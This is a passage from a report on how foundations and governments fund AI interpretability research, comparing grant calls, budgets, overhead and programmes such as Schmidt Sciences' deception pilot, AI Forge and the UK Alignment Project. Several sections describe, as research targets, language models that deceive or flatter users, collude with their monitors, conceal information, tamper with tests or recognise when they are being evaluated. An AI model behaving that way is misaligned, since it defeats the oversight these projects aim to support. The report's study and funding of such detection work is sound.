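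For basic research, Open Philanthropy instead wanted new ways to find the features a model represents, "with a focus on diversifying beyond sparse autoencoders" (SAEs). It considered SAEs a significant breakthrough but listed several problems with them. They leave errors that larger dictionaries do not seem to remove, and they sometimes split one general concept into many narrow features. They may also miss features that are active most of the time, because their training favours rarely active ones. Applicants had to name the weakness they meant to address. A thoughtful change to an SAE could qualify, but Open Philanthropy was more likely to fund something substantially different because it didn't want the field concentrated on one small group of methods.

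It also invited proposals for interpretability benchmarks and for toy models, which are small networks that researchers study in place of large ones. Projects in these two areas did not have to outperform a black-box method. Applicants proposing toy models had to explain what researchers could learn from them about neural networks, preferably language models.

### Schmidt Sciences' pilot on deception

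Schmidt Sciences invited proposals for its interpretability pilot until 26 May 2026. The foundation wanted methods that detect deceptive behaviour in language models and steer the models away from it. It might invest much more if the pilot showed meaningful progress.

It defined deceptive behaviour as a contradiction between what a model says or does and what it internally represents as true or as the best action. Its examples include stating a known falsehood, expressing misleading confidence, leaving out relevant information, agreeing with a user at the expense of the truth, and tampering with evidence. Under this definition, a model that names the wrong capital for the state containing Dallas because it never learned the right one is making an error. A model that answers "Austin" to a neutral question but agrees with a user who insists on "Houston" may be deceiving the user.

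Schmidt Sciences' definition of deception is broader than Chris Olah's 2021 definition, which required an aim to persuade someone of a falsehood. A model that flatters users can count as deceptive without any such aim. That makes deception easier to find in existing models, but some of the cases have little to do with an AI system that hides its goals to escape control. The definition also depends on what a model knows, which researchers cannot yet measure reliably. Consistent answers to neutral questions and probe results both give some evidence of this, but they can disagree.

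Schmidt Sciences wanted tools that outperform baselines with no access to a model's weights, as proof that understanding the model's internals brings an advantage. On a strict reading, a probe that catches 90% of lies would fall short if another language model caught 92% by reading the same conversations. For steering, the foundation was especially interested in methods that beat both prompting and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning trains a model further on examples of the desired behaviour, which changes its weights but requires no understanding of what they do.

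Schmidt Sciences also offered to fund negative results that show where black-box fine-tuning consistently outperforms steering based on interpretability. Such results are hard to publish but can save other groups years of work. The offer also softens the demand for better performance, because a well-designed comparison is useful whichever method does better.

Schmidt Sciences set much stricter exclusions than Open Philanthropy. It would not pay for research on SAE training objectives unless the researchers measured the effect on monitoring or steering. It also ruled out general auditing techniques, forecasts of how models will generalise, and uses of interpretability in science, unless the project explicitly tested what the work contributed to detecting, steering or assessing deception.

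| | Open Philanthropy's technical safety call, 2025 | Schmidt Sciences' interpretability pilot, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Reduce the risk that AI systems pursue goals nobody gave them | Detect deceptive behaviour in language models and steer models away from it |
| Favoured interpretability work | Practical uses of white-box methods, estimates of rare misbehaviour, alternatives to SAEs | Detection and steering methods that beat black-box baselines in realistic use |
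| Excluded or discouraged work | High bar for new, more transparent model designs; lower priority for small changes to SAEs | SAE research with no test on monitoring or steering; other interpretability research with no test on deception |
| Size | Typically $50,000 to $5 million | $300,000 to $1 million, including overhead |
| Length | Typically six months to two years for a single project | One to three years |
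| Compute offered | Money for cloud computing and API credits | Money, or access to the foundation's own computers |
| Reporting | No schedule in the call | Interim and final reports, plus meetings with programme officers |

Schmidt Sciences' offer of computing power matters most for the smallest grants. A grant of $300,000 over three years leaves about $91,000 a year after 10% for overhead. At the University of Alabama at Birmingham's minimum rates, this would pay for one PhD student and leave about $40,000, enough to rent one or two H100s at specialist cloud firms' September 2026 prices. A group with access to Schmidt Sciences' processors could spend that $40,000 on something else.

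Schmidt Sciences staff and outside reviewers judged the proposals together on criteria that included scientific rigour and feasibility, as in an NSF review, and fit with the foundation's research agenda. Programme officers would meet grantees to learn what the money had achieved, but the foundation promised that these meetings would not be evaluations. The foundation therefore had most of its influence before making the award, through the wording of the call.

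### The broader Science of Trustworthy AI call

Schmidt Sciences ran a second call at the same time, with a deadline of 17 May 2026, for research on understanding, predicting and controlling risks from the most advanced AI systems. Applicants could request either up to $1 million or between $1 million and $5 million or more, over one to three years. The foundation was most interested in ambitious proposals for the larger sums and preferred collaborations between several laboratories. It also offered computing, API credits and help from software engineers at its Virtual Institute for Scientific Software. The engineers could be particularly useful to interpretability groups, which struggle to pay for such staff through research grants.

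Interpretability was one possible method in this call. In the accompanying research agenda, Schmidt Sciences asked how training shapes a model's internal representations, and when models behave as if they represent beliefs and goals. It also asked whether researchers could tell from a model's internals that it had learned a substitute for the intended goal, such as winning users' approval instead of helping them. Another open question was when steering a model by intervening on its features, circuits or representations has advantages over training it on its behaviour. Applicants to the pilot had to propose either a steering method that might outperform behavioural training or a study of where such methods do worse. Applicants to the broader call could study why either approach works.

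The broader call could therefore fund some basic research that the pilot excluded. But these proposals competed with others on evaluations, human oversight and groups of interacting AI systems, and Schmidt Sciences still wanted a plausible argument that success would reduce risks from advanced AI.

### Three proposals under both calls

Suppose three university groups each want $500,000 for two years. One has a new training objective that lets SAEs reproduce a model's activations with 10% less error using the same number of active features. Another plans to build a probe that detects when a chatbot is lying. The third wants to find the circuit a language model uses to add two-digit numbers.

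The SAE group's proposal would be eligible under Open Philanthropy's call, but weak. A 10% improvement on a standard measure is close to what the funder called hill-climbing, or making small changes to an existing technique to raise its score. The proposal would be stronger if the group showed that its objective solves a known problem, for example by recovering features that are active too often for ordinary SAEs to find. The group would then test the result on SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs.

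The same proposal is out of scope for Schmidt Sciences' pilot. The group could make it eligible by using its new features to detect deception, then comparing the detector with an ordinary probe and with a language model that reads the conversation. This would be a different project, because most of the work would go into collecting examples of deception and building fair comparisons, and the new training objective might make no difference.

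The lie detector fits both calls. Open Philanthropy was especially interested in probes that track truth and falsehood, and preferred those that detect a model's own false statements to those that classify sentences someone else wrote. It also wanted to know whether a probe trained on artificial examples, which are easier to produce, still works on real ones. For Schmidt Sciences, the group would need examples in which the model evidently knew the truth. Otherwise its probe might detect mistakes or unusual topics instead of lies.

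The two funders could still disagree about the lie detector's results. Suppose the probe did slightly worse than a text-reading monitor but caught different lies. Open Philanthropy's rules explicitly allowed for that outcome. Schmidt Sciences asked for tools that outperform baselines, although a reviewer might accept a combined system that does. A careful group would plan to report results for the probe alone, the monitor alone, and the two combined.

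If the group studies the arithmetic circuit in a full-sized language model, the project doesn't clearly fit any of Open Philanthropy's 21 areas. The funder expected to support some work outside those areas but gave priority to work within them. The group could instead study a small network as a toy model. Neel Nanda and colleagues had already fully explained one that does modular addition, the kind of arithmetic used on a clock face. Open Philanthropy considered their work a concrete example of success but worried about relying too heavily on that network and very similar ones. Another addition circuit would need to have an interestingly different structure.

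Schmidt Sciences would reject the arithmetic project from its pilot because adding numbers correctly has nothing to do with deception. The group would have a better chance with the broader call, where it could ask why training produces one method of addition when several would fit the data, and whether the answer predicts how the model behaves on unfamiliar problems. That is close to a question in the foundation's agenda, but the reviewers would still have to believe that a result about addition could eventually apply to a model's goals.

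### A 10% limit on overhead

Schmidt Sciences limited indirect costs to 10% in both calls. If this means 10% of direct costs, a $1 million grant can include up to $90,909 for university overhead. If it means 10% of the whole grant, the limit is $100,000.

Suppose a $1 million federal grant to Northeastern University includes $200,000 for tuition and servers, which carry no overhead. The group can spend another $500,000 on salaries and other costs, and the university charges 60% overhead on that amount, or $300,000. The group gets $700,000 for research, about $209,000 less than under Schmidt Sciences' terms. The difference would pay a postdoc at the Alabama minimum for almost three years.

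The university does much worse. If the Schmidt project also spends $200,000 on tuition and servers, its other direct costs come to $709,091, which would bring in $425,455 in overhead at the federal rate. Schmidt Sciences pays $90,909, so the university has to find the other $335,000 or so elsewhere. A wealthy university can absorb this for a few projects, but one with little spare money may hesitate to let its researchers apply, even though the terms are very attractive to the laboratory.

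### Why funders wanted comparisons with black-box methods

When Open Philanthropy wrote its call, it knew of few practical tasks on which interpretability had beaten black-box methods. Its guide to the research areas cited an experiment by Durmus and colleagues, in which steering SAE features to reduce bias in a model's answers worked no better than rewording the instructions. Wu and Hilton had found that importance sampling estimated rare behaviour more accurately than extrapolating from a model's activations. Importance sampling searches among inputs that are more likely to cause the behaviour, then corrects the estimate for that choice of inputs.

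Probes had a better record in experiments. Researchers had used them to detect falsehoods, harmful answers and code that tampers with its own tests. But as far as Open Philanthropy knew, nobody had shown that they were useful for overseeing AI systems under realistic conditions.

In March 2025, while the call was open, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on SAEs. The team had tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. An ordinary probe on the model's activations worked well, even on kinds of prompts missing from its training data. Probes that used SAE features did worse on those unfamiliar prompts. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority. Google DeepMind had released its own Gemma Scope SAEs less than a year earlier, so the result was hard to dismiss as the view of outsiders who disliked the method.

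Open Philanthropy published its call for alternatives to SAEs before the DeepMind results came out, so the results cannot explain why it asked for them. They may have influenced Schmidt Sciences, which a year later excluded SAE research with no test on monitoring or steering. One would expect such an exclusion from a funder that took the results seriously, but the foundation gave no reason for its decision.

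By 2026 the evidence for probes looked stronger. Schmidt Sciences described probes trained on labelled examples as the best available method for detecting deceptive behaviour, but added that no detector yet worked for every kind of deception and that nobody could reliably steer a model to be completely truthful. The case for white-box methods had improved, but mainly because of probes, a simple technique that requires little understanding of how the model works.

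### The case for basic research

Open Philanthropy made part of the case for basic research in a footnote to the original version of *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025). It acknowledged that fundamental research often takes years or decades to produce useful techniques, but argued that they could still arrive in time if AI progress is slow or if society decides to slow it down. If progress is fast, AI assistants might do much of the remaining research, and work done now could make those assistants more reliable and give them something to build on.

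The argument from slow progress has since become harder to make within the organisation. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger wrote that continued fast progress increasingly looked like the default. That leaves long-term research relying mainly on a deliberate slowdown or help from AI assistants. An assistant can test thousands of candidate circuits, but people still need ways to check its explanations, and developing those checks is also basic interpretability research.

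Open Philanthropy described three situations in which a probe might outperform a monitor that reads text: the monitor is less capable than the model, it cannot detect subtle problems in the output, or it is colluding with the model. These situations should become more common as models improve, so a method that loses to a text-reading monitor on current models might outperform it on later ones. A funder that requires methods to beat the monitor immediately could abandon such a method too early.

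Researchers can partly answer this by creating the difficult situations now. They can pair a strong model with a weak monitor, or train a model to conceal something and see which method finds it. Open Philanthropy suggested looking for such cases, including models that keep hiding information after someone asks for it directly. This comparison tests white-box methods more fairly than an ordinary benchmark does, but its value depends on how closely the artificial concealment resembles real concealment.

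Comparisons are less suitable for problems nobody has thought of. Google DeepMind's researchers knew they were looking for harmful intent and could label examples of it. An SAE produces features that nobody chose in advance, and it might reveal something for which no probe exists. Finding such unforeseen problems was Olah's main reason for wanting to understand networks. Schmidt Sciences' pilot had little room for this work because it targeted deception and excluded general auditing unless applicants tested what the auditing contributed to finding or reducing deception.

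Supporters of applied work can fairly reply that interpretability researchers have had trouble telling good explanations from bad ones. Open Philanthropy noted that researchers had never agreed on how to measure progress or on what counts as evidence for a claim about a model's internal computation. An explanation can look convincing in a paper and still be incomplete, and researchers may learn what they missed when it fails to help with steering or monitoring. This is why Open Philanthropy also wanted projects that investigate why current techniques fail.

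The stronger case is for funding both practical methods and work that improves understanding, as Open Philanthropy tried to do. It required black-box baselines when researchers claimed a method was useful and other kinds of evidence when they claimed it improved understanding. Schmidt Sciences' narrower pilot makes sense as a test of one application, but it would be a poor model for the whole field because a group studying the structure of representations would have to add a deception experiment that might have little to do with its question.

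### What the funders have paid for

Coefficient Giving says its technical AI safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. The average grant was therefore less than $785,000. Berger said the 2025 call helped produce the increase. The totals also include grants made outside the call, and the letter does not give the number of applications or interpretability's share of the money.

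The 2024 grants to Northeastern, Harvard and Atticus Geiger's group were about a quarter of the $10.8 million projected in the October 2024 count, but about 6% of the $46 million total. The two totals cover different categories, and the database probably lacked many grants at the time of the count, so neither percentage reliably measures interpretability's share.

Programme officer Jake Mendel helped write the interpretability and theory parts of the call. In Mendel (2025), *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, he says he spends most of his time encouraging better applications by writing calls, suggesting research topics and steering applicants towards more ambitious plans. The researcher Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 for computing. After several conversations, Mendel gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million for a project on proving that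 software is correct, which became the company Theorem.

A fellow grantmaker commented under Mendel's post that his sections of the call had brought in better proposals, and that he had funded dozens of projects. The colleague thought many of the researchers would not otherwise have worked on AI safety. If so, the money did more than pay for research that was already under way. But both grantmakers were writing to recruit staff, and neither listed the projects. Another commenter, who had criticised the funder before, thought most of its grantmakers did not understand the hardest problems in alignment well enough to fund the right work.

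The team was also short of time. It had only three grantmakers and had to "aggressively triage" promising proposals, according to Coefficient Giving's *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety* (2025), a job advertisement from late that year. The team made more than 200 grants in 2025, or more than one a week for each grantmaker. Under such pressure, an application that closely matches the published criteria has an advantage over one that takes a specialist several days to understand.

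Few individual awards from the call are easy to identify. Granted AI, a website that lists grants, reproduces a September 2025 announcement from Ohio State University that Huan Sun had won two of them. Markel (2026) reported in *Event Recap* that Ohio State's awards from Coefficient Giving totalled more than $800,000. The awards covered failures of generalisation, unintended behaviour by AI agents, and language models that collude with the systems monitoring them. All three subjects fit the call, but the description does not mention interpretability.

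In April 2025, the month the main application period ended, Open Philanthropy recommended a gift of $743,500 to Stanford University for interpretability research led by Christopher Potts. In its entry for the gift, Good Ventures describes the purpose only as research on AI interpretability, places it under risks from advanced AI, and mentions neither the 2025 call nor any safety test that the work must pass. If Stanford also classified the money as a gift, Potts's group had considerable freedom in how to use it. So Open Philanthropy could still support an established researcher on very general terms while it was asking applicants for detailed comparisons.

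Schmidt Sciences still had both its 2026 calls open when Markel described them to faculty in March, and it planned to tell applicants the results that summer. According to Markel, its earlier awards at Ohio State included $500,000 to Sun, Yu Su and Zhiqiang Lin for AI safety and $92,364 to Sachin Kumar for research on keeping language models safe while they are in use.

### Coefficient Giving's terms since the call

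Coefficient Giving said in a late 2025 advertisement that it hoped to update and reopen the technical safety call, perhaps permanently, if it could hire enough people. In March 2026, Markel told Ohio State's faculty about two programmes that accepted applications at any time. One supported capacity building, including training and developing the field, and the other helped individuals move into AI safety careers. A student might use the career programme to enter interpretability, but neither programme had replaced the 2025 call for research projects.

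By May Coefficient Giving was putting more effort into starting new projects itself. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post by a member of its staff, said that the AI teams were identifying gaps, finding people to fill them and helping those people set up new organisations, and had closed one of their open calls to make time for this. Coefficient Giving expected to direct around $1 billion from Good Ventures to AI work in 2026, covering policy and other subjects as well as technical research. In September it was advertising *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of ambitious AI safety initiatives.

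This approach suits a researcher who is ready to leave a university and start an organisation better than a professor who wants two PhD students and some GPU time, even though far more money is available than in 2022. Another research call remains possible. MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, which describes a training placement with the technical safety team, lists writing a section of a future call among the trainees' tasks.

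## Government programmes since 2025

Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences funded interpretability research hoping to detect AI systems that deceive people or pursue goals nobody gave them. When the White House addressed interpretability in July 2025, it was mainly concerned that the armed forces could not depend on unpredictable AI systems. That same summer, the British government announced a fund for alignment research, and a small German university had just finished testing a European version of NDIF.

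### Interpretability in the AI Action Plan

The Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. AGORA's online collection of AI policy documents includes the text as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan's short passage on interpretability notes that engineers know broadly how language models work but often cannot explain a particular output. This makes models hard to predict, and so hard to trust in defence and other uses where lives are at stake. The White House hoped that research breakthroughs would let the United States use AI more fully in national security. A safety funder might pay for the same research to find out whether a model is too dangerous to release.

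The White House recommended three actions, without giving a budget for any of them:

- The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, would lead a programme on interpretability, control and robustness against attack. Its partners would be NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models.
- The next national plan for AI research would give priority to the same three subjects.
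- The Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, CAISI, NSF and academic partners would organise a hackathon, in which academics would test AI systems for transparency and security flaws.

In September 2025 the White House's budget and science directors sent all research agencies a memo that listed the "interpretability, controllability, and steerability" of AI systems among the priorities for federal research, according to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025).

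The plan's section on open-weight models may matter just as much to academic interpretability groups. The White House called these models essential for academic research and wanted leading American ones, partly for their geostrategic value. It also proposed financial markets for computing power, so that academics and start-ups would not need long contracts with cloud companies. *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, found no such federal market by late August 2026. Of the plan's 103 recommendations, the audit counted seven as completed, 54 partly implemented and nine in progress. It could not verify the other 33 from public information. The Wilson Center's written account does not discuss the interpretability programme or the hackathon.

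### AI Forge, the programme that followed

AI Forge is a joint programme of DARPA and NSF. In January 2026 they brought together eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies to agree on research problems. Universities will do the research, but DARPA does not list them among the participants. *AI Forge* (2026), DARPA's resulting guide for applicants, sets out 15 challenges, five of them under interpretability.

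The first interpretability challenge is closest to what academic groups already do. DARPA wants to know which internal mechanisms cause a model's decision and how they behave under stress, so that operators can predict and audit the model. The Dallas experiment at Anthropic produced this kind of causal evidence on a small scale. DARPA regards existing academic work as promising proofs of concept that are not yet robust enough for a mission.

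Two of the other challenges could also suit such groups. One is to automate explanations for different kinds of user while checking that they are true, since a fluent but false explanation could make people trust a system too much. The other is to work out why an AI agent took a particular series of actions. But DARPA defines interpretability broadly, and the remaining two challenges don't require looking inside a model. One is to trace failures that appear only after many interactions, explicitly without access to the model's internals. The other is to judge AI-generated science when the system's knowledge exceeds the experts'.

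DARPA also includes white-box methods under AI control, suggesting steering a model's activations as one way to correct an agent while it is working. The same part of the guide describes systems whose learned goals differ from what their operators intended, the worry behind Open Philanthropy's 2021 call. Some people in the safety community welcomed the programme. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shared a letter from DARPA's programme manager, Matthew Marge, and described the programme as a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military use.

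DARPA argues that companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no immediate profit. That is only partly true of interpretability, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind both have teams working on it. The argument is stronger for tools that military operators could use under time pressure, or that must meet formal certification standards.

### What AI Forge offers a university group

In June 2026, DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) asked universities to describe their capabilities and said that projects would receive $750,000 to $3 million or more, for up to a year. The first round had a lower maximum of $1.5 million per project, including overhead, with computing on top, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the website of the forum that runs the programme. If Northeastern charged its 60% overhead rate on every cost in a $1.5 million project, the researchers would have $937,500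 to spend.

That is generous for 12 months, and nearly twice what David Bau's group received per year from Open Philanthropy's 2024 grant. But a PhD takes several years, so a professor who hired a student would need other money to fund the rest of the degree. The lead researcher must spend at least 20% of their time on the project.

Each university may submit only one five-page abstract per round, on one of the 15 challenges, so a group like Bau's would first have to win an internal contest against colleagues who work on cybersecurity or robotics. A governing council then invites some applicants to a pitch day and chooses the winners, and the nonprofit Riverside Research negotiates their contracts. DARPA expected to make "several" awards a year. Six awards of the maximum size would cost $9 million, as much as the whole four-year NDIF award, but they would be spread across three fields.

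Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead a project, though someone on an H-1B visa can serve as a technical lead. According to GovSignals, every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must submit a written justification and identity documents and get approval before the pitch stage. This is a burden for a laboratory with many international students.

DARPA promises access to the computing power and models of leading AI companies. In the first round this meant cloud services, and applicants had to estimate how much computing or how many model credits they would need. The published terms do not specify whether any company will let researchers see a closed model's activations. A team with ordinary credits could work on the challenge about long series of interactions but would need an open-weight model for the one about internal mechanisms.

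By late August 2026 the forum had 129 participating institutions, including Northeastern, and no active projects. In late October DARPA's programme page, *AI Forge*, reported nearly 130 responses to the June request and listed no awards. More than a year after the Action Plan, DARPA had an agenda and a selection process but had not announced any interpretability projects.

### Cuts and new priorities at the National Science Foundation

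NSF is a partner in AI Forge, but its earlier support for interpretability came through NDIF and ordinary research grants, mostly from its computing directorate. The University of Florida's *NSF Announces Reorganization* (2026) reports that this directorate kept its programmes in place but replaced its divisions with broader themes, following an agency-wide restructuring announced in December 2025. The division that funded NDIF therefore probably no longer exists in its old form.

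Funding is a more serious problem. Mervis reported in *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say* that NSF was cutting hundreds of basic science programmes by 20% to 30% or more, although its total budget had fallen by only 3%. NSF had not explained the cuts, but unnamed sources suspected that it wanted the money for X-Labs, a new $1.5 billion initiative to turn research into products and industries. Nature's *NSF set to issue lowest number of new grants in four decades* reported that the agency was withholding $1 billion for a White House project.

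The administration asked for much deeper cuts for the 2027 fiscal year. According to the American Institute of Physics, the request would reduce the computing directorate's budget by 63% and the number of new NSF research grants from 5,800 in 2025 to 2,100, though the average grant would be 14% larger. Congress decides the final budget.

The same request would cut NSF's technology directorate by 43%. Erwin Gianchandani, who runs that directorate, spoke for NSF when it announced AI Forge. If Congress agreed to both cuts, more of NSF's remaining interpretability money might come through programmes with a national purpose, and less through grants for questions that professors choose themselves, such as Ziyu Yao's early-career award. None of these figures covers interpretability separately, so the effect on the field is unknown.

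NSF's "Super Intelligence" focus area is mainly a new name for what the agency previously called artificial intelligence. President Trump signed an executive order called "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence" on 29 September 2026, and NSF's *Super Intelligence* says the agency is changing its vocabulary to comply. The page covers NSF's research institutes and the National AI Research Resource, among other programmes, and puts the agency's spending in this area at more than $700 million a year. Interpretability researchers may now have to look for funding calls under a different heading, but the change adds no money for interpretability.

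On 4 August 2026 NSF announced $100 million in new money for regional AI infrastructure hubs, which are meant to give researchers, students and teachers more access to computing and data through partnerships between states, universities, companies and philanthropies. The budget is 11 times NDIF's, but the purpose is to help scientists use AI in their own fields, for example by giving biologists GPUs to predict protein structures. An interpretability group might also get time on a hub's processors, but it would have to load and run its own models unless the hub set up something like NDIF.

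None of these changes has had a documented effect on NDIF. NSF had committed most of the money by August 2025, though it could still withhold the rest. A larger risk comes after the agreement ends in 2028, when Northeastern would have to ask for new money from an agency that may be making far fewer grants.

### The UK's Alignment Project

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, launched the Alignment Project in 2025. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared the initial budget of £15 million (about $20 million) with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had spent on technical alignment and oversight the year before. Coefficient Giving's own figure for technical safety in 2024 is $46 million, so Transformer must have used a much narrower category. Another British agency, ARIA, was already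 spending £59 million on its Safeguarded AI programme.

In February 2026 the government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced that the Alignment Project's funding had grown to £27 million and that its first awards would go to 60 projects in eight countries. The total works out to about £450,000 per project. OpenAI provided £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

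The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists the other funders, which include Canadian and Australian government bodies, the British research agencies UKRI and ARIA, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and several smaller philanthropies and investors. Schmidt Sciences and the AI companies support academic safety research both through their own programmes and through this government one. The £27 million is therefore not all British public money, and adding it to the companies' own totals could count some of it twice.

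Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. Researchers can also get cloud computing, API credits and regular advice from the institute's own alignment researchers. At the launch, the technology news site DIGIT reported that up to £5 million in cloud credits would be available. At Amazon's September 2026 prices, £5 million would rent between 70 and 110 H100s for a year, or one to two for each of the 60 projects. That is useful for training probes or small sparse autoencoders, but a group working on the largest open models would need several times as many.

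The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* gives the project two goals: to prevent AI systems from doing things that threaten collective security, even when they try to, and to design systems that do not try. Neither goal specifies a method. Interpretability could help with the first by detecting a harmful plan in a model's activations, and with the second by showing how training produces a harmful goal. Economists, complexity theorists or cognitive scientists could propose different approaches, and the institute wanted applications from as many disciplines as possible. It also accepted projects on problems that its agenda did not list. Interpretability groups therefore faced broad competition, but they did not have to beat a black-box baseline to be eligible, which was a requirement in many parts of Open Philanthropy's 2025 call.

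The institute's overview does not divide the awards by subject, so it is unclear how much of the money went to interpretability. One academic project is close to interpretability work, though its funder does not describe it that way. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany, announced a two-year grant to Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping, which pays for five full-time researchers. The researchers are studying whether AI models can tell when they are being tested, which could make black-box tests misleading. Probes or steering could help answer this, but so could comparing a model's behaviour in realistic and artificial settings.

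In February 2026 the government still expected to open a second round, and the page on research areas gave summer 2026 as the date. By August the UK AI Security Institute was saying that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, but that it expected to offer other academic grants.

### A European copy of NDIF

European researchers can use Northeastern's free service only if they have an American collaborator. Europe has powerful public supercomputers, including LUMI in Finland and MareNostrum 5 in Spain, but they were not designed for short, interactive experiments on a model already loaded in memory. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis et al., 2025) describes an attempt to fill this gap with a European Deep Inference Fabric. The team installed NDIF's software at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Bavaria and tested it from 12 May to 25 June 2025, as part of a master's programme.

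The server had eight Nvidia A6000 GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory each. Applicants needed a European affiliation, a clear focus on mechanistic interpretability and an experiment that would run on the available hardware. The team chose 16 researchers out of 29 applicants, and those chosen came from Britain, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Austria and France.

GPT-2 used one GPU, an 8-billion-weight version of DeepSeek R1 used two, and a 70-billion-weight version used the other five. Different models could not share a GPU, which wasted a lot of memory. GPT-2's 124 million weights fill about a quarter of a gigabyte at two bytes each, but the model occupied a 48-gigabyte GPU. At that precision, the three models together needed about 158 of the server's 384 gigabytes, plus whatever the experiments used.

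Use grew steadily and peaked at more than 700 requests in a day near the end of the pilot. Researchers mostly used activation patching, as in the Louvre example, or a "logit lens", which shows what word a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. Heithoff and colleagues found that researchers mainly studied GPT-2 and the 8-billion-weight model, and used the largest model only occasionally. This slightly weakens the argument that a lack of hardware keeps academics on small models, since GPT-2 runs on a laptop. But six weeks is a short time to learn a new system, and researchers may have started with a model they knew.

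Respondents rated the service an average of 4.2 out of 5 for ease of use and for the introductory training, and 4.0 for how intuitive it was. About half thought it saved them 10% to 30% of their time, a third thought it saved 30% to 50%, and one person thought it saved more than 50%. All wanted to keep using it. However, few of the 16 participants gave feedback (the published percentages are consistent with just six respondents), and those who liked the service were probably more likely to reply.

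Some users waited up to 30 minutes to download activations, and slow downloads also make bulk work on NDIF difficult. Models sometimes froze, especially when the server was busy. Models split across several GPUs occasionally crashed when users tried to read their weights. This problem particularly affects large models, which such a service is meant to provide.

The team also tried to run the service on a supercomputing cluster at Friedrich-Alexander University in Erlangen and Nuremberg, which lent it eight AMD GPUs with four times the memory of the Ansbach server. Adapting the code to AMD's processors was fairly easy, but the cluster's rules caused more trouble. A shared interpretability service has to run continuously, and users could reserve machines on the cluster only for fixed periods. NDIF's software also runs in Docker, a system for packaging programs. Docker can require administrator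 rights, which shared clusters do not give users because a mistake or an attack could affect everyone. The team had to rebuild part of the software for another system, Apptainer, and ran out of time to make a full version.

These problems are as much about policy as engineering. NDIF runs on the Illinois cluster, which shows that a computing centre can host such a service if it is willing to set machines aside. NSF funds both, which must make this easier to arrange. The Ansbach team had access to the cluster in Bavaria only as an informal favour.

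Heithoff and colleagues thank their supervisors, the computing centre and the NDIF team but acknowledge no outside grant, so it appears that the universities covered the costs and students did much of the work. After the pilot, the universities agreed to keep the Ansbach server running for selected users. They were negotiating for access to newer H200 GPUs at Heilbronn University, had applied for a grant to build tools that require no programming, and had begun talking to possible funders about the rest.

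### Security, scientific access and economic competition

| | AI Forge | Alignment Project | eDIF pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Make AI dependable enough for military and intelligence use | Prevent AI systems from acting against people's intentions | Give European researchers access to the inside of large models |
| Place of interpretability | One of three research areas | One possible method | The reason for the service |
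| Support | Up to $1.5 million in the first round, plus computing | £50,000 to £1 million, plus computing and API credits | Free use of eight GPUs |
| Who could take part | US universities, one proposal each | Researchers in any discipline, with winners in eight countries | Interpretability researchers in Europe |

The American and British governments both justify their programmes by security but mean different things by it. For example, a group might have a probe that detects when a model recognises a test. In an AI Forge proposal, the group would argue that the probe helps officials judge whether good test results predict good performance on a mission. The British institute would care more about whether the probe catches a dangerous system that is hiding its intentions. The Ansbach team would need to know only that the group had a serious research question and that the model fitted on the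 team's GPUs.

Economic competition influences who can take part more than what they study. DARPA links AI Forge to "American AI dominance" and limits it to US universities. The British government also hopes that safer AI will encourage public trust and help the economy, yet it funded research in eight countries. This is presumably because a method for controlling dangerous models would be useful to Britain wherever it was invented. AI Forge's benefits may spread almost as widely. GovSignals says that projects should release their work under permissive open-source licences, so a laboratory in Beijing could use the resulting interpretability tools even though it could not apply for the funding.

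## Did safety goals change which projects were funded?

The match between what safety funders wanted and what their grantees studied has three possible explanations. Selection means that funders backed people who were already doing the work. Capacity means that the money let researchers do more of the same work, by paying for more students or processors. Topic steering means that researchers changed their questions to suit the funder.

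Each explanation predicts different evidence. Under selection, grantees should have published similar papers before the grant, and comparable researchers whom the funder turned down should have continued much as the grantees did. Under capacity, a group should study the same questions after the grant, but with more people, more experiments or larger models. Under topic steering, a group should take up a new question close to what the funder asked for, and comparable groups without the money should not.

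All three can be true of the same grant. Selection can also change what the field studies, even if no researcher changes their mind about what to work on. If a safety funder supports two laboratories out of ten because their work is relevant to deception, those two will train more students than the other eight, and in a few years more of the field will be working on deception.

### What grantees published before their grants

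The main academic grantees were studying interpretability years before Open Philanthropy's disclosed grants to them. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) and the NNsight paper by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues cite much of this earlier work. David Bau published a study of what individual units in image networks detect in 2017, five years before the first award. Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas helped develop a way to test a network's activations for human-chosen concepts in 2018, and the Harvard grant came in 2024. Atticus Geiger and Christopher Potts were matching networks' computations to causal models by 2021, and their awards came in 2024 and 2025.

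The timing is closest for Bau and Yonatan Belinkov. Applications for Open Philanthropy's first round closed on 10 January 2022. In February, Bau, Belinkov and their co-authors released a paper on finding and editing the facts that a GPT model stores, and in April the two won a joint award for work on how language models process knowledge. They must have done most of the work for the paper before they applied, so Open Philanthropy was paying them to continue that line of research.

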